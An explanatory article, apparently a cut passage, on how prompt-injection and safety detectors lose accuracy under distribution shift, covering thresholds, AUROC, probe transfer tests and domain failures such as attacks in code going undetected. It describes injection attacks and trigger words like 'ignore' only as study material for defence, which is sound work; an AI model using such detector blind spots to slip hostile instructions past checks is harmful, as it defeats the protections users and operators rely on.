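# How text detectors lose accuracy in new product domains and languages

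## How detectors score text and what can change around them

A text detector is a program that scores a piece of text and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, often run a detector on each input before passing it to the model. Some detectors target prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in an email, a web page or another document that the model will process. Others target requests that break a safety policy, questions unrelated to the product, or machine-written text.

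Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection detectors, point out that when such a gate misses an attack, the attack reaches the model, and when it raises a false alarm, a legitimate request ends immediately. Both errors can become more common even without new attacks. Developers tune a detector on one collection of text, but the product then receives different text because the company has added goods, entered a country or found new customers. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. How much a shift reduces accuracy depends partly on how the detector computes its score.

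### Detectors that work on vectors

An embedding-based detector turns the text into a list of numbers, a vector, and does everything else with the vector. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, describe a typical pipeline. A small pretrained network, the encoder, produces one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). The program averages these into a single vector of 384 numbers and divides it by its own length, so that every text becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. Texts with related meanings tend to land near each other. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

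sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product u · v.

The simplest way to score a text from its vector is to compare it with the vectors of known bad texts. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) stored the vectors of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. Their filter scores each new query by its highest similarity to any stored vector. It needs no training, and a developer can extend it by adding a vector.

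Comparing with an average is cheaper. The developer takes the mean of the vectors of known safe texts and treats closeness to that mean as a sign of safety. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested this rule on chatbot answers and found that it can fail outright. Write μₛ for the mean vector of safe answers and μᵤ for the mean of unsafe ones. On average, safe answers outscore unsafe ones by

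(‖μₛ‖² − μᵤ · μₛ) / ‖μₛ‖

and nothing forces this quantity to be positive. A safe and an unsafe answer to the same question share a topic, so the two means point in nearly the same direction, and the unsafe mean may reach further along it. Kadadekar took 1,743 pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe in each. With one common encoder, the safe average ranked the safe answer higher in 48.3% of pairs, slightly worse than a coin toss. Scoring along the difference μₛ − μᵤ, which requires unsafe examples as well, raised this to 73.1%.

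Distance to an average separates bad texts from harmless ones more easily when their topics differ than when they share a topic. But a detector that relies on differences in topic can lose accuracy when the topics change, as they do in a new product category.

A linear classifier learns its own direction from labelled examples. Ahmed and colleagues include logistic regression among their classifiers. It multiplies the vector x by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result z = w · x + b into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Researchers also train linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and call these classifiers probes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts and chose which layer's activations to use by cross-validation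 on those same prompts. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a probe trained on English alone and then applied, with its weights unchanged, to prompts in other languages, which directly tests whether a direction learned in one language carries over to another.

### Detectors that read the text

A model-based detector has no separate comparison step. One network takes in the text and puts out the verdict.

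Many released injection detectors are fine-tuned encoders. The developer starts from a pretrained network such as DeBERTa, adds an output for each class, and continues training the whole network on labelled examples. Shire and Kim fine-tuned two encoders on 27,093 prompts, roughly half of them injections. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) used three released detectors of this kind and scored each input by the probability the detector assigned to its attack class. Biswas also cut off every input after 512 tokens, so any later text had no effect on the score.

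The other kind of model-based detector is a language model with a prompt. A guard model is one that judges whether prompts or answers break a safety policy. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) prints a standard template that lists unsafe categories, gives the conversation, and then tells the model to answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and name any violated categories on the second. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models to answer a similar prompt with a single digit, 1 for an injection or 0 for none.

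The category list in such a prompt can change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that classify text according to a developer's own policy, supplied at the time of use. Output formats also vary. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that read policies, one guard model receives numbered rules and a transcript and outputs PASS or FAIL, while another prompt asks for a category and a risk score between 0 and 100. A score lets developers choose how strict to be, which a bare verdict does not. Shire and Kim had to exclude the guard model Llama Guard 3-1B from part of their comparison because it gave no continuous score in their set-up.

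### From a score to a decision

Let α be the share of harmless inputs that a developer is willing to block, for example 1%. The developer scores a set of harmless tuning examples and sets the threshold at the score that a fraction α of them exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues write this threshold as the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores. The rule doesn't use attack examples. The number of tuning examples matters because, in a small set, only a few examples determine the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set one group of thresholds on 200 curated prompts, so at α = 1% only two of those prompts score above the threshold.

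Many programs use a fixed threshold instead of tuning one. For classifiers, it is usually 0.5. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined programs that compare a cosine similarity with a fixed number. Most of them did this to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, not whether a text is dangerous. In the nine cases confirmed by reading the code, the constants ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. A threshold means little without the detector it is used with. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed and choosing each threshold by its performance on a validation set. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

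At any given threshold, a detector's operating point consists of two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and the detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. Jacob and colleagues measured PromptGuard, Meta's injection and jailbreak detector, at several thresholds on their benchmark. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. To reduce false positives to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, which lowered detection to 12.8%.

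AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates no company would accept in a product. Many researchers therefore also report the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of bad inputs that score above a threshold exceeded by 1% of harmless ones. Detectors can rank differently on the two measures. In the comparison by Jacob and colleagues, PromptGuard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765), but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught fewer attacks (12.8% versus 20.4%).

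For this last metric, researchers often choose the 1% threshold on the same harmless texts they test on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does so and states that the choice favours the detectors, since a real deployment has to fix its threshold in advance. Jacob and colleagues did the same and wrote that in retrospect they should have used validation data. A detection rate obtained this way shows how well the detector could do with a freshly fitted threshold, but not whether the old threshold still works.

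### What can change

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in training and the one in use. It classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes. An online shop with a detector in front of its customer assistant can encounter every kind.

The inputs may change while the correct label for any given text stays the same, which is called covariate shift. For example, a clothing shop starts selling garden chemicals, and customers ask how much of a product it takes to kill a wasps' nest. The question is harmless, but it resembles texts that the detector should block, and the tuning data contained nothing like it. Another example is a shop that tuned its detector on English and then receives queries in Polish.

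A change in document length alone can raise a detector's false-positive rate. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) examines a detector that cuts a document into windows and flags the document if any window passes the threshold. If each window of a harmless document independently triggers a false alarm with probability p, a document of N windows is flagged with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 2,000-word document with 402 windows and a p of 1%, that probability is 98%. The detector's ranking barely worsened at that length, with an AUROC of 0.9978, but its false-positive rate at the fixed threshold rose.

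The share of attacks among inputs may also change while attacks and harmless queries each look the same as before, which is called prior probability shift. For example, word might spread that the shop's assistant can be talked into issuing vouchers, and ten times as many people might try the same few tricks. The false-positive rate and the detection rate stay the same because the detector still gives the same kinds of text the same scores. As Biswas notes, rates measured within one class do not depend on how common that class is.

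Finally, the correct label for a text may change even though the text does not, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. If the shop opens accounts for teenagers, a question about wine gift sets that used to be allowed should now be blocked. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announces policies for this situation, written as prompts for a guard model. A detector that never receives the new policy keeps giving the same scores, and its error rates jump because the correct labels have changed.

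Launches tend to combine these changes. A new country can bring another language, a different share of attacks and a different law in the same week. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both parts of the distribution change at once because they considered them impossible to solve.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000,000 harmless queries and 1,000 attacks in a month, and the detector runs at a 1% false-positive rate and an 80% detection rate. It flags 10,000 harmless queries and 800 attacks, 10,800 inputs in all. Only 7.4% of the flags are right. That share is the precision, and it follows from a short formula, in which π is the share of bad inputs, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate:

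precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Now the shop enters a new market of the same size, where the false-positive rate is 5% and everything else is equal. The detector flags 50,000 harmless queries along with the same 800 attacks, and precision drops to about 1.6%.

| Case | Harmless queries flagged | Attacks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home market (F = 1%, D = 80%) | 10,000 | 800 | 7.4% |
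| New market (F = 5%, D = 80%) | 50,000 | 800 | 1.6% |
| Home market, every attack caught | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Home market, ten times as many attacks | 10,000 | 8,000 | 44.4% |

Catching every attack would lift precision in the home market by less than two points. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for a detector of rare events. His example, reproduced in Beznosov's (2012) lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, has a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. With perfect detection, two thirds of the alarms are genuine if there is one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, but the share falls to about 2% if there is one per 1,000.

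Precision is higher in the last row of the table than in the first only because there are more attacks to find; the detector is no better. A company can use precision to estimate how much of its reviewers' time is wasted. But precision alone can't show whether a detector still works in a new setting, because it depends on both how common attacks are and how well the detector separates them from other text. The false-positive rate and the detection rate measure that separation without depending on how common attacks are.

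The second row shows why the two rates should be reported separately. After the launch, the detector blocks 40,000 more harmless queries a month, a fivefold increase. Anyone who tracks only attacks would miss this and conclude that the detector transferred perfectly, because it catches 800 of 1,000 attacks both before and after the launch. Pooled accuracy also hides the increase, since it falls only from about 99% to about 95%, which looks tolerable.

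Many evaluations report end-to-end attack success, the share of attacks that get the protected model to do what the attacker wants. This is a sensible measure of the whole system's security, but it leaves out harmless queries, so the 40,000 don't affect it. It also depends on the protected model, which is why Shire and Kim object to using it to judge detectors. Jacob and colleagues gave 200 simple injections to four language models with no detector in place, and the models followed between 43% and 59% of them. If the 200 attacks that get past the shop's detector succeeded at those rates, there would be 86 successes with one model and 118 with another, even though the detector is the same. A change of model can also hide a decline in detection. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 60% in the same month that the shop switched to a model that follows injections half as often, the number of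 successful attacks would stay the same.

Alanova and colleagues report both kinds of figure, and the two differ widely. On one benchmark, their filter cut successful attacks by 96.2% on average, but it caught 25.6% of unsafe English prompts when false positives were held to 1%. In a further test of how many stored examples the filter needs, it caught 98.1% of unsafe English prompts with the full collection but also flagged 80.1% of harmless ones. The 96.2% cut is hard to reconcile with the stricter setting and fits the looser one much better, which a reader could not tell from that figure alone.

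### Testing with a frozen threshold

To isolate the effect of a shift, the tester sets the threshold on harmless data from the original population, then keeps the detector's weights, stored examples and threshold fixed while changing one population at a time. The tester can replace the harmless queries with ones from the new market and keep the same attacks, or replace the attacks and keep the same harmless queries, recording both error rates each time. A threshold set to flag 1% of the original harmless texts has transferred if it still flags about 1% of the new ones. To test a new policy, the tester relabels the same texts, and a guard model that reads policies should get the new policy in its prompt.

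Biswas follows the freezing part of this protocol by setting each threshold at the 0.99 quantile of scores on one harmless collection and applying it unchanged to every other collection. Shire and Kim likewise fix all thresholds before any of their stress tests. Leaving entire datasets out of training similarly keeps them from influencing what the detector learns. Recalibration, which means adjusting the threshold or the mapping from scores to probabilities without retraining, should come after performance is measured with the frozen threshold, since doing it first would erase the effect under study.

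People most often neglect to change only one population of texts at a time, which makes the results hard to interpret. Meta reported that PromptGuard detects 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8%. The two tests used different harmless texts and different attacks. The labels may not have matched either, because Jacob and colleagues used PromptGuard's "jailbreak" output as a stand-in for injection, on the advice of its developers. We can't tell from these two numbers alone what caused the gap.

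In a cleaner case from the same paper, Jacob and colleagues trained a detector only on requests from applications and set its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on such requests. When they ran it on ordinary chatbot conversations, all of them harmless, it flagged 2.15% of them. At a stricter threshold, set for a 0.1% rate, it flagged 0.38%. Adding conversations to the training data reduced these rates to 1.61% and 0.18%. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.998 on the full benchmark, so the difference was not visible in that metric.

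Measuring effects of this size takes a lot of harmless text. If a detector flags 5 out of 500 harmless test prompts, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.3%. A test set that small would be enough to detect a jump to 5%, as in the shop's new market, but could easily miss a doubling to 2%.

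## Testing a probe on datasets it has never seen

Even with a frozen threshold, a test isn't fair if its texts come from the same sources as the training texts. Developers of injection detectors usually pool several public datasets and set aside a random part for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the pool into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. The detector is never tested on the texts it was trained on, but its training set includes other texts from the same datasets.

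Testing on unseen datasets matters because datasets are easy to tell apart. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pools 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. One contains 10,000 harmless emails from the energy company Enron. Another, Mosscap, contains about 10,000 attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot, and Fomin put the same system prompt, including the password, in front of each attempt. After a random split, a probe can classify both datasets correctly by recognising an Enron email or that system prompt, without learning anything about attacks. Fomin merged a very small dataset into Mosscap for testing, which left 17. Six of these are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so the source determines the label for 11 of the 17.

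Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which meant training a probe on 16 datasets, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this for each dataset. Recognising a text's source doesn't help the probe in this test, because the training data attached no label to that source. It can even lower accuracy if the new texts resemble a training dataset with the opposite label.

### How much the probes lost

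The probes were logistic regressions on a language model's activations at the last token of the user's message, a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin computed a pooled AUROC over the predictions for all datasets together. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was left out of training in turn, a drop of 8.4 points. The drop was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The probes for all four models had scored above 0.99 under cross-validation, so those scores did not indicate which would lose most.

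Part of this drop may come from pooling scores from different probes. Each of the 17 left-out datasets has its own probe, so the pooled AUROC compares malicious texts scored by one probe with harmless texts scored by another. If some probes give higher scores to all texts, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. Cross-validation also pools several probes, but they trained on nearly the same mixture of datasets, so their scores are probably more comparable. Within single datasets that contain both classes, the left-out AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the probes did rank some datasets poorly.

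Six datasets come with an official test set, which allows a comparison dataset by dataset. Fomin used a fixed threshold of 0.5 throughout.

| Dataset | Content | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
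| qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Overridden instructions | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Manipulated context | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, and deepset's official test set has only 116 texts, so its small drop in accuracy could be zero or close to ten points. The other 11 datasets have no such pair of figures. Some of them were hard for a probe when they were left out of training. The Llama probe caught 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, but 90.8% of those in AdvBench.

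Enron and Mosscap are the most informative rows because each has only one class, so its accuracy reflects a single kind of error, while the other four rows mix two. On Enron, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On Mosscap, the detection rate fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. The false alarms on Enron probably occurred because most of the email left in training was malicious. One of the remaining datasets consists entirely of injections in emails. Another, BIPIA, is 95% malicious, and many of its injections are hidden in emails. The harmless datasets still in training were mostly questions and instructions. When Fomin left those out in turn, the false-positive rate stayed between 0.4% and 7.6%.

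A company that adds email to an assistant could have the same problem, but the size of the increase would depend on its threshold. Fomin used a threshold of 0.5, which was not tuned for a low false-positive rate. Biswas points to another evaluation, by Gate AI, that combines leave-one-dataset-out testing with a single global threshold set for a low false-positive rate. This also tests whether the threshold transfers to the held-out dataset.

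The results also depend heavily on the language model behind the probe. InjecAgent is a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of tools that an AI agent uses. When it was left out of training, the probe detected 98.9% of these instructions with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found similar instability across other kinds of detector. Fine-tuned encoders did best overall, but no detector was best in every test, and a simple word-based model remained competitive on one difficult benchmark.

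### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin used sparse autoencoders to find out what the probes had learned. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer one whose entries, called features, are almost all zero. The one for Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072, of which about 47 are nonzero for a given token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, and they label it by reading the texts that activate it most. Labels in Fomin's examples include "toxic roleplay" and "garbled characters".

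Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features, which gives every feature j a weight wⱼ, and then trained it again with each dataset left out. If wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight without dataset i, the retention of the feature is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0 with all the data, 3.6 without Enron and 0.12 without jayavibhav. If no other omission lowers it further, its retention is 0.12 / 4.0 = 0.03, which means that nearly all its apparent value came from jayavibhav. A negative ratio means that the feature changed from evidence of an attack to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

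Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 for Gemma-3-27B (44%). The range of 28 to 44% comes from only these two models, the ones for which suitable autoencoders existed. It also depends on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on malicious texts than on harmless ones, so anyone checking only how often a feature is active on each class would have kept them.

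Low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious, though. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection. A feature that responds to requests for a secret would be a sensible sign of such an attack, but would lose most of its weight without Mosscap. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts traced back to Mosscap. When Fomin removed all the identified shortcuts, the average AUROC on mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

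A separate classifier, trained only to name the dataset a text came from, was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder features and 89.1% using the raw activations. Guessing uniformly among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest would be right about 14% of the time. A probe could therefore use information about the source, but these results don't show whether it does.

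Fomin tested the second point more directly by finding the 16 directions in the activations that best separate the datasets and deleting them before training the attack probe. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, compared with 0.02 points after deleting 16 random directions. It should have risen if the probe had been relying on the dataset directions only as a shortcut. The effects on individual datasets were much larger, with detection rising by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that identify an attack, so deleting the former also removes some of the latter. Six other standard remedies, including several ways of reweighting the training data, changed average accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

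### What changes along with the dataset

The main objection to leave-one-dataset-out testing is that it measures the total drop in performance without identifying the cause, because a new dataset differs from the old ones in topic, format and attack type all at once. A developer can't use the 25-point drop on jayavibhav to predict whether new product categories will hurt a detector, since the kinds of attack and the way people collected them may matter more than the subject. The same problem affects a much-quoted result for guard models. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts also disguised their purpose in new ways, so the result mixes the effect of unfamiliar prompts with the effect of new kinds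 of attack.

Fomin's data partly separate the effect of an unfamiliar dataset from that of an unfamiliar attack category. Enron contains no attacks, so new attack types can't explain the false alarms on it. Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of training, instead of single datasets. For harmful requests, this lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 44.6%, so having one such dataset in training had helped a great deal with the other. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in documents or tool output, accuracy dropped by one point or less. In those two categories, training on related datasets had barely helped, and an unfamiliar attack category lowered accuracy little beyond what an unfamiliar dataset already had.

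A cleaner design would change one property of the text at a time and hold the others fixed. To test the effect of topic, the tester would embed the same attacks in documents with the same length and layout but different subjects. To test the effect of format, the tester would write the same request as an email, a chat message and a support ticket. Each format would need to include both harmless and malicious texts, so that the probe could not infer the label from the format.

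In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes rely on phrasing. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the requests and keep the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless texts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the false-positive rate on the two datasets tested fell to between 0% and 17%. The meaning was harmless in both versions, so the phrasing must account for most of the false alarms. But some of the substitutions are odd English that real customers wouldn't write. Each probe had also trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, which makes it especially easy to learn to rely on phrasing.

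In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separately tested three kinds of change on probes with a different task, judging whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They had a language model rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet prose. Probes trained on the textbook style had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in that style. When the same questions were written in the other styles, AUROC fell by 0.095 on average. In a separate test, new medical specialties lowered AUROC by 0.031. Moving to another exam collection lowered it by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in the other.

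The larger of these two drops exceeds the style and specialty effects added together. Mishra and colleagues also ruled out question format by rewriting 100 questions from the harder collection in the layout of the original exam, which left AUROC at 0.559 against 0.561. By elimination, the remaining cause is how the exam writers constructed the items, most plausibly how they wrote the wrong answers. If attack probes behave similarly, new subjects may hurt performance less than a leave-one-dataset-out test suggests, and the way people produced the dataset may hurt it more. But the proportions may not carry over from medical exams to injections.

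### Why some probes for factual errors transfer better

A detector can avoid large losses on new datasets. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to predict from Qwen-2.5-7B's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. They trained it on one of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the others. Most AUROC values on unseen datasets were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer. The detector is a small neural network with millions of weights rather than a linear probe, but its greater capacity probably doesn't explain the difference. A two-layer network that Fomin tried on Llama had a pooled AUROC of 0.841 on left-out datasets, which was worse than the linear probe.

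The transfer scores of Bhatnagar and colleagues are no higher than Fomin's, but they look better because they dropped less from the scores on the training data. The question-only detector scored only 0.82 to 0.87 on the dataset it was trained on, while Fomin's probes scored above 0.99 on theirs. Predicting whether a model knows an obscure fact is hard even on familiar data, and a dataset with no easy shortcut can't produce an inflated score.

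The question-answering datasets lack shortcuts partly because each contains both questions that the model gets right and questions that it gets wrong. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of correct answers ranged from 31% to 57%, so a question's source is a poor predictor of its label. In Fomin's collection, the source often determines the label because some datasets contain only one class. Fomin addresses this by looking only at datasets with both classes, excluding the imbalanced BIPIA, and still finds an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points. This weakens the shortcut explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the probes tested on those datasets had still trained on all the single-class ones.

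The metrics differ too. Bhatnagar and colleagues computed AUROC within each dataset, which needs no threshold. Fomin measured accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5, although the best threshold for individual left-out datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

The labels also differ in what they describe. Whether a model will answer correctly is a fact about the model, and its activations may carry information about this that the question's wording does not. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Answer Needed* by comparing linear probes on activations with classifiers on a separate embedding of the question, both trained on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The embedding classifiers were slightly better on TriviaQA, but the probes beat them by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about cities and by 10 to 22 on the birth years of notable people. Whether a text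 is an attack depends on the text and on what the application is supposed to do, so an attack probe has no comparable fact about the model to detect. Language models do represent harmfulness in some form, since the models that Wang and colleagues probed recognised at least 96.5% of the harmful requests in two datasets when asked directly, although the probes had not found that information.

Probes for factual errors do not transfer well to every subject. All the trivia-trained probes tested by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) compared seven datasets and found that probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to biology or mathematics. Bhatnagar and colleagues also used two of those three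 sets. Training on all the other tasks together did not close the gap. Most pairs of probes pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the more similar two probes were, the better each worked on the other's task.

A probe can even do worse than chance on a new dataset. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other types of true and false statements, so it usually rated false statements as more truthful than true ones. A probe trained on all the types did well on each, but this didn't test it on a type it hadn't been trained on.

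Researchers could test whether single-class datasets cause the drop by adding harmless texts to each of Fomin's malicious datasets and attacks to each harmless one, in the same format and from similar sources. They would then leave one dataset at a time out of training. If the drop shrank to a few points, single-class datasets would be the main cause, and developers could fix much of the problem by collecting better training data. If it stayed near its present size, the probes would be failing to detect anything common to attacks from different sources.

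## Injection detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming text

Fomin's datasets differ in subject, format and type of attack all at once. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim test several of these changes separately on three detectors. Two are fine-tuned encoders, DeBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. The third is a word-frequency baseline that counts single words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to those that appear in few texts, and passes the weighted counts to a logistic regression. They trained each detector five times on the same prompts with different random seeds, and the baseline came out identical every time.

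About half the attacks came from three public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the rest. The model also reworded every harmless prompt taken from four public collections of instructions and chats. Shire and Kim kept all versions of a prompt in the same split, so no test prompt is a rewording of a training prompt.

They chose thresholds by F1, a score that combines both kinds of error:

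F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of harmless texts flagged, and FN the number of attacks missed. A detector without errors has an F1 of 1. For each trained detector, Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 on 3,989 validation prompts, kept the one with the highest F1, and fixed it before any other test. This rule doesn't hold the false-positive rate to a target. The chosen thresholds varied so much between seeds that most of the published averages use 0.5 instead. The results below also use 0.5 unless another threshold is given.

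The benchmark then reports each of these tests separately:

| Test | Harmless texts | Attacks | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar text (same sources as training) | 1,848 | 2,070 | Both |
| Harmless prompts about security | 1,472 | 0 | False alarms |
| Disguised attacks | 0 | 405 | Missed attacks |
| New domains | 1,000 | 1,000 | Both |
| New formats | 999 | 999 | Both |

Testing only on familiar text and disguised attacks would have revealed no problem with the detectors. On familiar text, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.988, DistilBERT 0.983 and the baseline 0.966. Both encoders caught about 99% of the disguised attacks and the baseline caught 97%, but the training data had contained the same kinds of disguise.

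### Opposite failures on code and legal text

For each of four domains, Shire and Kim took 250 harmless texts from a collection they used nowhere else in the benchmark, such as European Court of Human Rights cases for the legal domain. GPT-4o-mini wrote 250 attacks in each domain's vocabulary. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five seeds.

| Domain | DistilBERT: false-positive rate | DistilBERT: detection rate | Baseline: false-positive rate | Baseline: detection rate |
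|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2% ± 0.2 | 99.9% ± 0.2 | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Legal | 25.4% ± 19.8 | 99.2% ± 1.8 | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% ± 0.9 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% ± 2.2 | 43.5% ± 15.1 | 0.4% | 91.6% |

DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks in programming text but rarely flagged harmless code. On legal text, it caught almost every attack but also flagged a quarter of the harmless texts. A coding assistant using this detector would let many injections through, and a legal assistant would reject a lot of legitimate work even if its attack detection rate were excellent.

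DistilBERT's F1 over all four domains was 0.889. A detector would have the same F1 if it caught all 1,000 attacks but flagged 250 of 1,000 harmless texts, or if it missed 200 of the attacks and raised no false alarms. Calculated from the average rates in the table, F1 is about 0.59 on code and 0.88 on legal text, which shows that DistilBERT did worse on code but not whether its errors were missed attacks or false alarms. DeBERTa's F1 over the four domains was 0.960. Shire and Kim don't break that score down by domain, so DeBERTa could also be missing attacks or raising false alarms, though less often.

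DistilBERT flagged 2.5% of familiar harmless text and the baseline flagged 5.1%. Both flagged smaller shares of the medical and financial text, so a new subject did not by itself raise the false-positive rate. Something more specific to the legal texts must have caused the false alarms. Shire and Kim don't identify the cause, but the baseline's word weights suggest a possible one. "Disregard", "guidelines" and "directives" count strongly towards an attack, and legal writing often uses such words. Very common words such as "the" and "and" had even larger weights, so dense prose of any kind may score higher than the short instructions in the harmless training data.

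The 25.4% figure varies widely between seeds, with one standard deviation either side spanning about 6% to 45%. A developer who trains DistilBERT once could therefore get a fairly usable legal detector or a very bad one. The familiar test would hardly distinguish them, because F1 there varied by only 0.002 between seeds. Shire and Kim take the result as evidence that over-blocking occurs, but don't trust its exact size. The baseline supports their reading, since it works quite differently, has no variation between seeds, and flagged 25.2% of the same texts.

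Each domain also has only one collection of harmless text and one generator of attacks. Court cases are a narrow sample of legal text, and a tenant's question about a deposit might score very differently. Biswas found an extreme version of this problem in a detector built on sentence embeddings, which flagged essentially every document from outside its training domain, harmless or not. Biswas concluded that it was detecting the domain rather than injections.

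### Harmless prompts that mention security

Researchers had known that detectors overreact to certain words. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts and chose 113 words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. Four openly available detectors each correctly classified less than 60% of this test set, called NotInject.

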